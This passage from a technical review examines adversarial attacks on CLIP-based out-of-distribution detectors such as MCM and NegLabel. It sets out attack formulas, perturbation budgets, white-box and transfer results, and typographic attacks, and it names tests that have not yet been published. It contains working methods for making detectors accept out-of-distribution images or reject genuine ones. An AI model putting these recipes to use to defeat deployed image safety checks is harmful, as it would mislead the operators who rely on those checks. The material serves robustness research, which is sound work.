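MCM requires a somewhat larger turn, because the other class names lie in similar directions and their cosines with the image feature rise too. If every pair of class names had a cosine of 0.7, an invented figure, the attacker would have to turn the feature about seven degrees in the direction that separates the chosen name from the rest to restore the full gap of 0.10. The change of pixels needed to produce such a turn depends on the encoder and has to be measured.

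### Four attack objectives

An attacker changes the pixels to increase or decrease a quantity called the objective. The experiments on CLIP-based detectors use four objectives. Fort changes the OOD score directly. Inkawhich and colleagues move the image's feature either away from where it started or towards the feature of one class name. Adaloglou and colleagues move it towards the feature of an ID image.

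In the table, *v*(*x*) is the image feature of *x*, *t* is the text feature of one class name, *z* is an ID image and δ is the change of pixels. All four objectives also require an image encoder whose gradients the attacker can compute.

| Objective | Main quantity | What else the attacker needs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the score (Fort) | Raise or lower *S*(*x* + δ) | Text encoder, all the names in the score, the scoring formula | Either one |
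| Move away from the start (Inkawhich and colleagues) | Lower cos(*v*(*x* + δ), *v*(*x*)) | Nothing | ID image rejected |
| Move towards a class name (Inkawhich and colleagues) | Raise cos(*v*(*x* + δ), *t*) | Text encoder, one class name | OOD image accepted |
| Move towards an ID image (Adaloglou and colleagues) | Raise cos(*v*(*x* + δ), *v*(*z*)) | One ID image | OOD image accepted |

#### Changing the score directly

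Fort's attack applies the gradient of the score repeatedly:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n \pm \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}(x_n)\right)$$

Here η is the step size. The attacker uses the plus sign to raise an OOD image's score and the minus sign to lower an ID image's score.

For CLIP, Fort reused the two lists of ID and outlier names from the 2021 detector. With *s*ᵢ for the cosines with the ID names and *n*ⱼ for those with the outlier names, the score is in effect

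$$S(x) = \max_i s_i(x) - \max_j n_j(x)$$

Only the best-matching outlier name and the best-matching ID name affect the score. If a photograph of a horse best matches "horse" among the outlier names and "camel" among the ID names, the attack changes the pixels to move the image's feature away from "horse" and towards "camel". The same method works for MCM and any other score with a usable gradient.

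A direct attack is the most efficient of the four for small changes, because it follows the gradient of the score that decides the outcome. It also requires the most knowledge, because an attacker who has the wrong class names or formula computes the gradient of a different score.

The usual attack on classification requires similar knowledge but has a different aim. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, write it as

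$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(\ell(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where ℓ contains the scaled cosines with all the class names, *y* is the right class and the cross-entropy loss grows as the probability of *y* falls. The attacker needs every class name and the right label, and succeeds if the label changes.

An attack can change an image's predicted label without changing its OOD score. If it lowers the image's similarity to the right class from 0.30 to 0.20 and raises its similarity to a wrong class from 0.20 to 0.30, the label is wrong but the MCM score is still 0.01104. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested how well the maximum softmax probability separates clean images from images attacked to change their labels. AUROC ranged from 58.27% to 99.98% across 45 combinations of dataset, model and attack. An attack's success in changing labels is therefore poor evidence of how well an attack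 on the OOD score would work.

#### Moving away from the start

The attack that Inkawhich and colleagues call Away From Start uses neither the class names nor the score:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

The feature *f* is the image encoder's output before CLIP projects it into the space shared by images and text. The attack therefore also works on image models that have no text encoder. The attacker doesn't need a label, other images from the task, or any knowledge of the detector.

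Inkawhich and colleagues use a four-class example to explain why such a blind move should work. Images of airplanes, trains, dogs and cats occupy four regions of the feature space, and the detector rejects everything outside them. A feature that moves far enough from one region will probably land outside all four.

Lowering all the cosines equally leaves MCM's score unchanged, so distance alone does not guarantee that an ID image is rejected. The attack has to shrink the differences between the cosines. In the 100-class example, the ID image has a cosine of 0.30 with the best class and 0.20 with the other 99, and the best cosine must end up less than about 0.068 above the others. The attack can lower the best cosine below about 0.268 or raise the other 99 above about 0.232. In the second case, MCM rejects the image because it now matches every class fairly well.

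A short derivation shows how a blind move can flatten the differences. Suppose the altered feature has a cosine of *c* with the original feature, and the new part of it matches every class name equally well. Both vectors have length 1 and *u* is the direction of the new part:

$$v' = c\,v + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;u$$

The new part adds the same amount to every cosine, so it doesn't change the differences between them. The original part multiplies every difference by *c*, so the gap of 0.10 becomes 0.10*c*. MCM rejects the image when *c* falls below about 0.68, which corresponds to a turn of 47 degrees. If the class names have a cosine of 0.7 with one another, an attacker who knows the list and aims directly at the gap needs a turn of only about three degrees. An attacker who doesn't know the task therefore needs a much larger turn.

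The new part of a real feature won't match every class equally. If it favours another listed class, the detector may accept the image under the wrong label. Inkawhich and colleagues used CLIP-Interrogator, a tool that finds text to fit an image's feature, to interpret attacked features. After an attack, the tool described a red salamander as a "painting of a cat", which the four-class detector might accept as a cat. More often the description kept the subject but became vaguer, as when a hamburger was described as a sandwich, or mentioned a strange texture.

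They also plotted the features of ImageNet-20 images in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. On the model under attack, images altered by up to 4/255 still lay among the clean ones. At 8/255, they formed a separate cluster that was hard to distinguish from ordinary OOD images. This fits the idea that the features move out of the ID regions, but t-SNE distorts the distances between clusters, so the plot is only a rough guide.

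#### Moving towards a class name

To make the detector accept an OOD image, Inkawhich and colleagues maximise

$$\cos\big(v(x+\delta),\, t\big) - \alpha\cos\big(v(x+\delta),\, v(x)\big)$$

The first term turns the image feature towards the text "this is a photo of a ⟨class name⟩". The second, weighted by α, pushes the feature away from its starting point. The attack doesn't need the second term in principle, but includes it because it had helped altered images mislead other models.

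An attacker needs to guess only one class name on the list, such as "cat". Raising the image's cosine similarity to that name directly raises the plain maximum-cosine score. It raises MCM's score only if that cosine rises more than the average cosine across the classes, which is harder to ensure when the classes are similar breeds of pet.

Inkawhich and colleagues start from random noise instead of a photograph and optimise it until the detector accepts it as a chosen class. They call the results distal images. These images show some structure, but the researchers argue that they would still count as OOD under the usual rules for natural photographs. They did not test the attack on natural OOD images, and they expect its success to depend on how closely the starting image is related to the target class.

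#### Moving towards an ID image

Adaloglou and colleagues use an image as the target instead of a name. They minimise

$$-\cos\big(v(z),\, v(x+\delta)\big) + \beta\,\ell_{\text{smooth}}(\delta)$$

where ℓ_smooth is the average squared difference between the changes to neighbouring pixels, and β is its weight. One of their examples gives a photograph of a deer, which is OOD for the task, nearly the same feature as an apple, which is ID. The attacker needs the apple photograph but not the word "apple".

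They say the attack affects all OOD scores. This follows if the match is exact and the detector uses only the image's overall feature, as MCM, NegLabel and the Mahalanobis distance do, because two images with the same feature then get the same score. The argument is weaker when the match is only partial. It also doesn't cover GL-MCM, which compares separate regions of the image with the class names, because two images can have the same overall feature but different regional features.

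The two targets should also produce different scores. A real photograph of an apple has a cosine similarity of perhaps 0.3 with its class name, so an image that copies the photograph's feature gets an ordinary ID score. An attack that targets the text can raise the cosine above the values real photographs reach.

Adaloglou and colleagues call the changes invisible to humans, but this is doubtful because they limited the number of optimisation steps and not the size of the perturbation. With 250 steps of roughly 0.001 each, a pixel value could in principle move by about a quarter of its full range, far more than a limit of 8/255 allows. They also report that, without smoothing, the changes were quite visible along the edges of the square patches that the encoder divides the image into.

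### What negative labels change

Little in MCM counteracts an attack that raises one ID cosine, but NegLabel's negative labels should still match an OOD image after the attack. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a temperature of 0.01 and 100 groups of 100 negative labels. The effect of an attack follows from the paper's formula but is not an experimental result.

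Each label has a weight of e^(cosine/τ) in the score. A rise of 0.07 in one cosine multiplies that weight by

$$e^{0.07/0.01} = e^{7} \approx 1{,}097$$

At MCM's temperature of 1, the same rise multiplies it by only 1.07.

Suppose the OOD image from the 100-class example has a cosine of 0.27 with the best negative label in a group and 0.20 with the other 99 labels there. Dividing every weight by that of a label at 0.20 gives the following totals:

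| | Best ID cosine | Total for ID names | Total for negative labels | ID share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.23 | 119 | 1,196 | 0.09 |
| After the attack | 0.30 | 22,125 | 1,196 | 0.95 |

The detector's score for this group rises from 0.09 to 0.95, even though the image matches its closest negative label as well as before. Splitting the labels into groups doesn't prevent this rise, because every group's score is calculated with the same ID names.

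The negative labels make the attack somewhat harder because the chosen ID name needs a higher cosine than the best negative label, not just the average class. If the best negative label in the group had a cosine of 0.30, the same attack would reach a score of only 0.50, and the ID name would need a cosine of about 0.33 to raise the score to 0.95.

The table holds the image's cosines with the negative labels fixed, but moving the feature changes these too. NegLabel chooses labels that are far from the ID names, so moving the feature towards an ID name should raise most of these cosines less than the cosine with that name. The selection rule that makes negative labels useful for ordinary images may therefore make them poorly suited to countering this attack.

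A low temperature magnifies the natural differences between ID and OOD images in the same way that it magnifies the effect of an attack, and the threshold reflects those larger differences. The factor of 1,097 therefore doesn't mean that NegLabel is a thousand times easier to fool than MCM. The calculation shows only that negative labels don't prevent the attack.

A rejection attack that makes an ID image match a single negative label can lower NegLabel's score by at most 0.01, because the label belongs to only one of 100 groups. Lowering the cosines with the ID names lowers the score in every group. Lowering all the cosines equally, including those with the negative labels, doesn't change the score, just as with MCM.

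When Jiang and colleagues call NegLabel robust, they mean robust to changes of style. They tested it with black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes as ID images, which nobody had chosen to change the score. NegLabel's average FPR95 was 27.42%, compared with 70.13% for MCM.

### Words written on the image

Visible text can also mislead CLIP. If someone sticks a label reading "dog" on an object, CLIP may respond more to the word than to the object. This kind of attack, called a typographic attack, needs no gradients or copy of the model. It also has no perturbation budget, since the text completely replaces some pixels. Inkawhich and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of threat because the manipulation is obvious.

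Published tests of typographic attacks mostly concern classification. *Less is More* (2023) describes a test set made by writing the name of the most easily confused class on each ImageNet image. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) compares 579 attack texts and counts an attack as successful if CLIP's top label is no longer correct. *Dyslexify* (2025), which proposes a defence, lists earlier attacks on zero-shot classification, object detection, image generation and models that answer in text. The list does not include OOD detection, and there seems to be no published test of typographic attacks on MCM or NegLabel scores.

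Those classification results don't show how the scores would change. In the *Less is More* test, the object belongs to one listed class and the written word names another. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own class, 0.31 with the written one and 0.20 with each of the other 98. The label is wrong, but the MCM score is 0.01114, slightly higher than before, and the detector accepts the image. Writing a listed class name on an OOD image could raise its score in the same way as the attack that moves the feature towards a class name, but by how much is an open question.

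## How far do the scores move when the attacker has the model?

Three studies, one from 2022 and two from 2023, attacked CLIP-based OOD detectors with full access to the image encoder. All three found large effects, but their designs differ too much for the results to support a ranking of the attacks or the detectors. Only Inkawhich and colleagues attacked MCM in its published form.

| Study | ID classes | Images attacked | Image encoder | Largest pixel change | Error sought |
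|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | CIFAR-100 | 128 CIFAR-10 images | CLIP, and a transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 1/255 | OOD image accepted |
| Adaloglou and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | CLIP ViT-G | No limit | OOD image accepted |
| Inkawhich and colleagues | Oxford Pets, ImageNet-20 | 1,000 images of random noise | CLIP ViT-H/14 | Starts from noise | OOD image accepted |
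| Inkawhich and colleagues | Oxford Pets, Food-101, ImageNet-20, ImageNet-100 | Every ID test image | Six versions of CLIP | 16/255 | ID image rejected |

### A change of 1/255

Fort attacked the scores directly, using the gradient of each detector's score to change 128 CIFAR-10 images so that they would score as more ID-like. These images are OOD when CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset. Fort left the CIFAR-100 images unchanged.

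| Detector | AUROC before (%) | AUROC at 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ID and outlier names | 94.68 | Below 10 |
| Maximum softmax probability, fine-tuned transformer | 94.28 | 27.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance, same transformer | 97.98 | 41.33 |

An AUROC below 50% means that the attacked OOD images usually score higher than real ID images. For CLIP, an attacked image outscores, on average, more than 90% of the ID images. At the usual threshold, any image the detector rejects outscores at most 5% of the ID images. With an average above 90%, the detector can reject only about a tenth of the attacked images, so at least 89% must pass.

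A change of 1/255 is the smallest that an ordinary image file can record in a colour value. A later attack on CLIP's classification also succeeded within this limit. In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026), ten gradient steps lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder from 61.5% to 0.0%.

Fort's method may understate what an attacker can do at 1/255. In the Mahalanobis tests, each of the 30 steps moved every colour value by 0.0003, so the whole attack could change a value by up to about 2.3/255. Fort then estimated each image's score at the point where its largest change was 1/255, which can come after about 13 steps. An attack that kept adjusting the pixels within the 1/255 limit would have had more steps to find a better perturbation.

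#### Is CLIP the weakest of the three?

Fort calls CLIP by far the least robust technique in the study. CLIP's features and the score computed from them both differ from those of the other detectors, so the experiment doesn't show which one makes CLIP less robust.

Fort's CLIP score depends on a list of outlier names, so an attacker can lower an image's best match on that list while raising its best in-distribution match. MCM doesn't use outlier names, so Fort's result can't replace a test of MCM at 1/255.

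The effect of an attack also depends on the image encoder. With a version of the fine-tuned transformer that takes 224 by 224 pixel images instead of 384 by 384, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 56.14% under attack, about 15 points higher than in the main test. Differences between ordinary classifiers can be even larger. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024), a detector called NNGuide had an AUROC under a standard gradient attack of 0.12% on a ResNet-50 and 33.60% on a Swin-T, both trained on ImageNet.

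The small sample is less of a problem, because with 128 attacked images the standard error of the AUROC is at most about four percentage points, much smaller than the drops in the table.

#### Outliers that are easy to recognise

A detector that separates clean images almost perfectly isn't necessarily harder to attack. Fort repeated the Mahalanobis test with photographs of house numbers as the OOD images, which look very different from the animals, plants and objects in CIFAR-100. The attack reduced AUROC from 99.40% to 34.47%, lower than the 41.33% for the CIFAR-10 images. Fort treats this as weak evidence that easy outliers may be more vulnerable, which is reasonable for a single pair of datasets. It at least shows that a good result on distinctive outliers, such as MCM's near-perfect separation of cars from plants, is little evidence that a detector can withstand attacks.

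Fort also used the attack in the other direction, to make an ID image score like an OOD one. On the Mahalanobis scale, where higher means more OOD-like, a picture of a crab went from about 1,000 to 2,800, a typical score for the CIFAR-10 images. This demonstration used a single ID image, whereas the AUROC figures all come from attacks on OOD images.

### Why copying an ID image leads to 50%

Adaloglou and colleagues used the same two datasets but a much larger CLIP model, ViT-G, whose image encoder has 1.8 billion parameters. They paired each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a random CIFAR-100 training image, then changed the CIFAR-10 image's pixels over 250 steps to bring its feature close to that of the CIFAR-100 image.

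They then tested two scores. One is the highest softmax value over the class names, as in MCM, but with six prompts averaged for each class. The other is a nearest-neighbour score, the image's highest cosine similarity to any ID training image.

| Score | AUROC before (%) | After the attack (%) | After the attack with smoothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM-type softmax | 94.2 | 49.5 | 51.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 87.6 | 50.3 | 55.8 |

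Both scores end near 50% AUROC because the attack makes each image copy the feature of a random ID image. If the copy were perfect, the attacked image would get the same score as its target, and attacked images would have the same spread of scores as ID images. An attacked image would then score higher than a random ID image about half the time, which gives an AUROC of 50%. An AUROC near 0% would require the attacked images to score higher than real ID images, and copying those images can't achieve that.

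For the nearest-neighbour score, this argument works only because Adaloglou and colleagues removed the target images from the collection before scoring. Otherwise, a perfect copy would have matched its own target with a cosine of 1. Almost every attacked image would have scored higher than the real test images, and AUROC would have dropped towards 0%.

Adaloglou and colleagues describe an AUROC of 50% as a random guess, but for someone running the detector, the result may be worse than that sounds. If the attacked images have the same spread of scores as ID images, 95% of them pass the usual threshold, just as 95% of ID images do. An attack that lowers AUROC to 0% can raise that share by at most five percentage points.

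The published AUROC doesn't prove that 95% of the attacked images passed, however, because the same AUROC could result if some scored very high and others very low. An AUROC of 49.5% implies only that at least about 48% passed, and Adaloglou and colleagues don't report FPR95 for the attack.

Smoothing the perturbation made the attack slightly less effective, especially against the nearest-neighbour score, probably because a smooth perturbation gives the attacker less freedom to match the target's feature.

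The main weakness of this experiment is that it didn't limit the size of the perturbation. The result shows that a very large CLIP model can give an altered image of a deer the score of an apple, but not how small the alteration can be, so it isn't comparable with Fort's result at 1/255.

### Noise that scores higher than photographs

Moving an image towards a class name can shift the score further than copying an ID image. Inkawhich and colleagues started from random noise and changed it over 500 steps to match a class name from Oxford Pets or ImageNet-20. They computed the gradients on two CLIP models together, one of which, ViT-H/14, was also the model under attack.

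| ID task | Distal images accepted by MCM (%) | Given the chosen label (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet-20 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |

For the pet photographs, MCM scored a real one higher than a distal image, which is altered noise, in only 2 of every 1,000 comparisons.

A photograph of a dog also shows a floor, a sofa and other things that the phrase "this is a photo of a dog" leaves out, so its cosine with that phrase stays fairly low. Ming and colleagues found that the cosine rarely exceeds 0.3 for ordinary images. But in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) attacked photographs on CLIP-type encoders and raised the cosine with a target phrase to as much as 0.63.

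In the earlier example with 100 classes, an ID image had a best cosine of 0.30, with the others at 0.20, and an MCM score of 0.01104. Suppose an attack raises one cosine to 0.63 and, as a side effect, all the others to 0.40. The score is then

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + 99\,e^{-0.23}} \approx 0.01255$$

This is well above the ID image's score, even though the attack doubled the cosines with all the wrong classes.

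#### Do the altered images show the target?

If an attack turned noise into a recognisable dog, accepting the image would hardly be an error. Inkawhich and colleagues count their distal images as OOD but didn't have people or another type of classifier identify them.

Yang and Zhou's experiment offers some indirect evidence. They altered ImageNet photographs to match the name of a different class, then used a separate, conventional classifier to measure how much evidence of that class the changes had added. On their scale, an equal blend of the original photograph and a real photograph of the target class scores about 5.4. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attacked images averaged between 0.08 and 0.39, depending on the encoder. With ordinary CLIP, the average was only about 0.8 even at 64/255, a very large perturbation.

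For ordinary CLIP, the amount an attack raised the image's cosine similarity to the target's name also had almost no correlation with how much evidence of the target the other classifier found. A higher cosine similarity therefore doesn't show that the image looks more like the target. These attacks started from photographs, so they don't settle whether the same is true of distal images, which start from noise.

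### ID images that MCM rejects

Inkawhich and colleagues also attacked every ID test image in four tasks, this time to make MCM reject it. The attack moved the image's feature away from its starting point without using the class names or the score. It ran for 20 steps with a budget of 16/255. Half the time, it randomly resized the image before computing the gradient, a technique meant to help the perturbation work on other models.

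The table gives FNR95 in percent when the attacker uses the same model as the detector. Without an attack, every figure would be 5% by definition. The last three models were trained on LAION, an open collection of images and captions from the web.

| CLIP model | Oxford Pets | Food-101 | ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 85.0 | 76.9 | 94.0 | 51.0 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 76.8 | 90.6 | 95.8 | 50.4 |
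| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 97.2 | 62.7 |
| LAION ViT-B/32 | 69.3 | 84.1 | 96.8 | 74.4 |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 97.9 | 80.6 |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 85.3 |

Larger models were no more robust to the attack. On every task, FNR95 rose with size among the three LAION models and was highest for ViT-H/14, the largest of all six models.

#### AUROC in the two attacks

For both this attack and the distal images, Inkawhich and colleagues use AUROC to measure how often a clean ID image scores higher than an attacked image. The two attacks push the scores in opposite directions, so they also move the AUROC in opposite directions.

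| Attack | AUROC if the attack has no effect | AUROC if it succeeds completely |
|---|---|---|
| Noise accepted as ID | Near 100%, if MCM rejects plain noise | 0% |
| ID image rejected | 50% | 100% |

On Oxford Pets with ViT-H/14, the AUROC is 0.2% for the distal images and 99.3% for the attacked ID images. Both figures mean the attack succeeded almost completely.

The rejection rate can also be modest when the AUROC is high. On ImageNet-100 with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the AUROC is 91.8%, but MCM rejects only 51.0% of the attacked images. The attack lowers most scores, but many stay above the threshold, which lies near the bottom of the range for clean ID images.

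#### Why ImageNet-100 looks more resistant

The figures for ImageNet-100 are lower partly because MCM often accepts OOD images on this task even without an attack. Inkawhich and colleagues also measured how many unaltered images from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures each model rejects at the same threshold. The table compares the two results for ImageNet-100, in percent.

| CLIP model | Attacked ID images rejected | Natural OOD images rejected, lowest to highest of the four sets |
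|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 51.0 | 56.1 to 85.0 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 50.4 | 60.5 to 90.2 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 62.7 | 48.6 to 75.0 |
| LAION ViT-B/32 | 74.4 | 52.6 to 59.4 |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 80.6 | 64.5 to 76.1 |

With OpenAI's ViT-B/32, MCM rejects only 56.1% of the unaltered images from Textures. If an attack made ID images look just like those textures, MCM would reject only about five percentage points more of them than it does under the actual attack. With the two LAION models, MCM rejects altered ID images more often than genuine OOD images from any of the four sets.

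The attack also changes the predicted labels of images that MCM accepts. On ImageNet-100, it reduced the classification accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 from 83.0% to 0.5%. MCM accepted 49.0% of the attacked images, so at least 48.5% passed the detector with a wrong label. These images count as failures of the attack under FNR95, but for many applications a wrong label is worse than a rejection, which would at least alert the operator to something unusual.

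### Smaller budgets and random noise

Inkawhich and colleagues varied the perturbation budget on Oxford Pets, computing the perturbations on LAION's ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 together. They report that the effect was still devastating at 8/255, half the default. The attack needed a much smaller budget against ViT-H/14, which the attacker had used, than against models the attacker hadn't used.

Uniform random noise with a strength of 16/255, added to the test images as a control, had very little effect compared with the attack. This is expected if random changes largely cancel out.

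In the plots of the feature space, the attacked images separated from the clean ones at 8/255 but not at 4/255, which suggests that the effect is weaker at the smaller budget. MCM may still be vulnerable at 4/255, because an attacker who knew the class names could follow the gradient of the MCM score instead, as Fort did with a different CLIP score at 1/255. None of the three studies tried this on MCM.

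### Missing tests

None of the studies altered photographs from iNaturalist, SUN, Places or Textures to make MCM accept them. Inkawhich and colleagues used these sets only for comparison. MCM's usual FPR95 figures, such as 30.91% on iNaturalist with ImageNet-1K as ID, therefore have no counterpart under attack. The attacks on CLIP used ID lists of at most 100 classes.

The closest substitute is Adaloglou and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 images with an MCM-type score. It shows that natural OOD images can pass as in-distribution after alteration, but the images are tiny and the perturbations had no size limit. A more useful test would alter the iNaturalist plant images within budgets such as 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and report FPR95 at a threshold set on clean ImageNet images.

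As of December 2026, there also seems to be no published attack on an OOD detector that uses SigLIP2 or PE-Core. The nearest test is Yang and Zhou's attack on the original SigLIP, one of their six encoders. The separate classifier found about as little evidence of the target class in SigLIP's attacked images as in ordinary CLIP's, but the experiment did not test whether a detector would accept those images.

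The newer detectors (GL-MCM, CLIPN, NegLabel, CSP and those that learn from incoming images) also appear to lack published tests against perturbations computed to change their scores. Most of them rely on the same CLIP image features as MCM, so there is little reason to expect them to resist such attacks, but nobody has measured how large a perturbation each would need.

#### Recent evidence from attacks on labels

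Vashagh and Razavi-Far reported the most recent related figures in October 2026, from attacks on CLIP's labels. They cite MCM, CLIPN and NegLabel but don't attack them. With CLIP ViT-B/16 and a standard gradient attack, the maximum softmax probability separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 67.43% on STL-10, 89.95% on CIFAR-10 and 99.42% on Tiny-ImageNet. The attack budget was about 8/255 on STL-10 and 10/255 on the other two datasets.

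The attack moved the score, but these figures don't show whether it went up or down. A rise would fit the pattern well. STL-10 has ten easily distinguished classes, so clean images probably already score close to 1 and have little room to go higher. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, which leaves more room for an attack to make CLIP very confident in a wrong class. If that explanation is right, an attack meant only to change an ID image's label could also make a softmax-based detector more likely to accept the image.

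## Can an attack succeed without access to the target model?

An attacker who has never seen a detector can still have a copy of its image encoder. Zero-shot detectors normally use an unmodified public model, and few organisations can afford to train one. Inkawhich and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker can therefore make a good guess at the target's model. They noted that a few CLIP models had far more downloads than the rest on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An attacker who guesses wrong may still succeed with a transfer attack from a related model.

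Downloads remain very uneven across models. In July 2026, OpenAI's page for CLIP ViT-B/32, *clip vit base patch32*, showed 23.7 million downloads for the previous month. In August, Google's page for a newer encoder, *siglip2 so400m patch14 384*, showed 0.8 million. Monthly counts for a single model also vary widely. CLIP ViT-L/14, the most popular of these models in 2023, had 28.8 million downloads on Hugging Face's list in April 2026, but only 6.4 million on its own page, OpenAI's *clip vit large patch14*, in August.

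These counts narrow an attacker's guess about the target's encoder to a handful of candidates. They don't show how many people run a detector. Automated systems inflate the figures for small models, according to Hugging Face (2026), and OpenAI's page lists any deployed use of CLIP as out of scope.

### Transfer between CLIP models

Inkawhich and colleagues tested transfer with the attack that moves an ID image's feature away from its starting point, at a budget of 16/255. They computed the perturbations on one or more source models, then ran MCM on CLIP models that the attack hadn't used. Their pool has eight CLIP models. Two are ConvNeXts, which are convolutional networks, and six are vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into square patches. The number at the end of a ViT's name is the patch width in pixels.

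The table gives FNR95 in percent. "Three sources" means LAION's ViT-H/14 and ViT-B/32 together with DINOv2, an image model from Meta.

| Target model | Oxford Pets, ViT-H/14 as source | Oxford Pets, three sources | ImageNet-100, ViT-H/14 as source | ImageNet-100, three sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 79.4 | 93.3 | 43.9 | 62.7 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 59.4 | 68.3 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 96.0 | 98.3 | 62.7 | 72.4 |
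| LAION ViT-B/32 | 81.4 | (a source) | 41.2 | (a source) |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 97.0 | 98.1 | 66.7 | 71.4 |
| LAION ConvNeXt-L | 91.4 | 96.2 | 53.1 | 64.5 |
| LAION ConvNeXt-XXL | 90.7 | 98.0 | 54.4 | 69.0 |
| Average | 89.8 | 96.8 | 54.5 | 68.1 |

The averages slightly overstate the benefit of extra sources because the three-source average excludes LAION's ViT-B/32, which is a hard target for ViT-H/14. On the six targets that both columns share, FNR95 rises from about 91% to 96.8% on Oxford Pets and from 56.7% to 68.1% on ImageNet-100. Most of that gain comes from the second CLIP model, since the averages without DINOv2 were already 96.2% and 66.6%.

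The choice of source model matters a great deal. ViT-H/14 was the best single source on three of the four tasks and within a point of the best on Food-101. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was the worst on all four, with averages of 53.3% on Oxford Pets and 30.3% on ImageNet-100. An attacker who picked the most downloaded model of 2023 would have done well if the target used it too, but much worse otherwise.

Some models reject attack images transferred from another model more often than those created using the model itself. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 rejected 76.8% of the pet photographs in the white-box attack but 93.0% of those created using ViT-H/14. Its classification accuracy was 1.2% in the white-box attack and 9.6% in the transfer attack. The white-box attack was therefore better at changing labels but worse at lowering scores, probably because it moved more of the photographs close to another listed breed.

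As in the white-box attack, some images pass the detector with a wrong label. With three sources on ImageNet-100, the target models accepted 31.9% of the images on average but classified only 10.4% correctly, so at least 21.5% passed with a wrong label.

Transfer attacks need a larger budget than white-box attacks. On Oxford Pets, with the two LAION models as sources, an attack on ViT-H/14 itself often needed only about half the strength to match the effect of the transferred images at 16/255. ConvNeXt-XXL was harder to affect than LAION's ViT-L/14, whose design is closer to that of the sources. In the plots of ImageNet-20 features, images transferred from ViT-H/14 to OpenAI's ViT-L/14 separated from the clean ones only at 16/255, versus 8/255 in the white-box case.

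### Transfer to models trained without captions

Meta's DINOv2 learns from images alone, and its SWAG model learns from weak labels such as hashtags. To test these models on Oxford Pets, Inkawhich and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on their features. One is linear, and the other predicts the breed from the labels of the most similar training photographs. With either classifier, the OOD score is the highest class probability. These detectors use labelled ID images, so they aren't zero-shot, but the attack still has to transfer from one image encoder to another.

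The targets were the large versions of both models. The DINOv2 and SWAG sources were smaller versions, and the two CLIP sources were again LAION's ViT-H/14 and ViT-B/32. The table gives FNR95 in percent at 16/255.

| Source | DINOv2, linear | DINOv2, nearest neighbours | SWAG, linear | SWAG, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP models | 79.2 | 47.8 | 91.5 | 76.7 |
| DINOv2 | 92.7 | 57.8 | 75.9 | 44.4 |
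| SWAG | 45.9 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 58.1 |
| Two CLIP models and DINOv2 | 95.5 | 65.5 | 91.6 | 74.2 |
| Two CLIP models and SWAG | 84.6 | 51.6 | 91.6 | 76.9 |

Attacks made with the two CLIP models worked better against SWAG than attacks made with SWAG's own smaller version, although this compares two source models with one. Mixing source models with different training methods nearly always helped, but adding DINOv2 to the CLIP models slightly reduced the effect on SWAG with nearest neighbours. Inkawhich and colleagues' conclusion that mixing always helps is therefore slightly too strong.

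The attack was weakest when images made on SWAG were tested on DINOv2 with nearest neighbours. Only 14.4% of them fell below the threshold, and the classifier still named 71.7% of the breeds correctly. The AUROC between clean and attacked images was 46.2%, so the attack hardly lowered the scores. In the opposite direction, from DINOv2 to SWAG, FNR95 was 44.4%.

The nearest-neighbour figures are lower throughout, but they don't show that the method protects the classifier. Its score measures how much the neighbours agree, not how close they are, so an altered photograph can be far from every training image and still get the highest possible score if its nearest neighbours all show the same breed. The images made on the two CLIP models reduced DINOv2's accuracy by about the same amount with both methods, to 38.1% with the linear classifier and 41.0% with nearest neighbours.

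### Transferred distal images

Inkawhich and colleagues also tested whether distal images, which start as random noise, transfer to another model. They made the images using LAION's ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 and tested them on OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with MCM.

| ID task | Distal images accepted (%) | Given the chosen label (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 69.4 | 77.8 | 79.6 |
| ImageNet-20 | 82.6 | 94.0 | 71.6 |

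For comparison, the same model accepted 0.4% to 9.6% of natural OOD images on Oxford Pets, depending on the test set, and at most 2.5% on ImageNet-20.

MCM accepted more than two thirds of the distal images, even though its AUROC of 79.6% suggests a moderately good detector. This can happen because a distal image needs to outscore only the lowest 5% of real pet photographs to pass the usual threshold. The AUROC means that a distal image outscores 20.4% of the real photographs on average. Each rejected image outscores at most 5%, so the accepted ones must outscore between 27% and 29% on average. On ImageNet-20, the accepted distal images outscore about a third of the real photographs.

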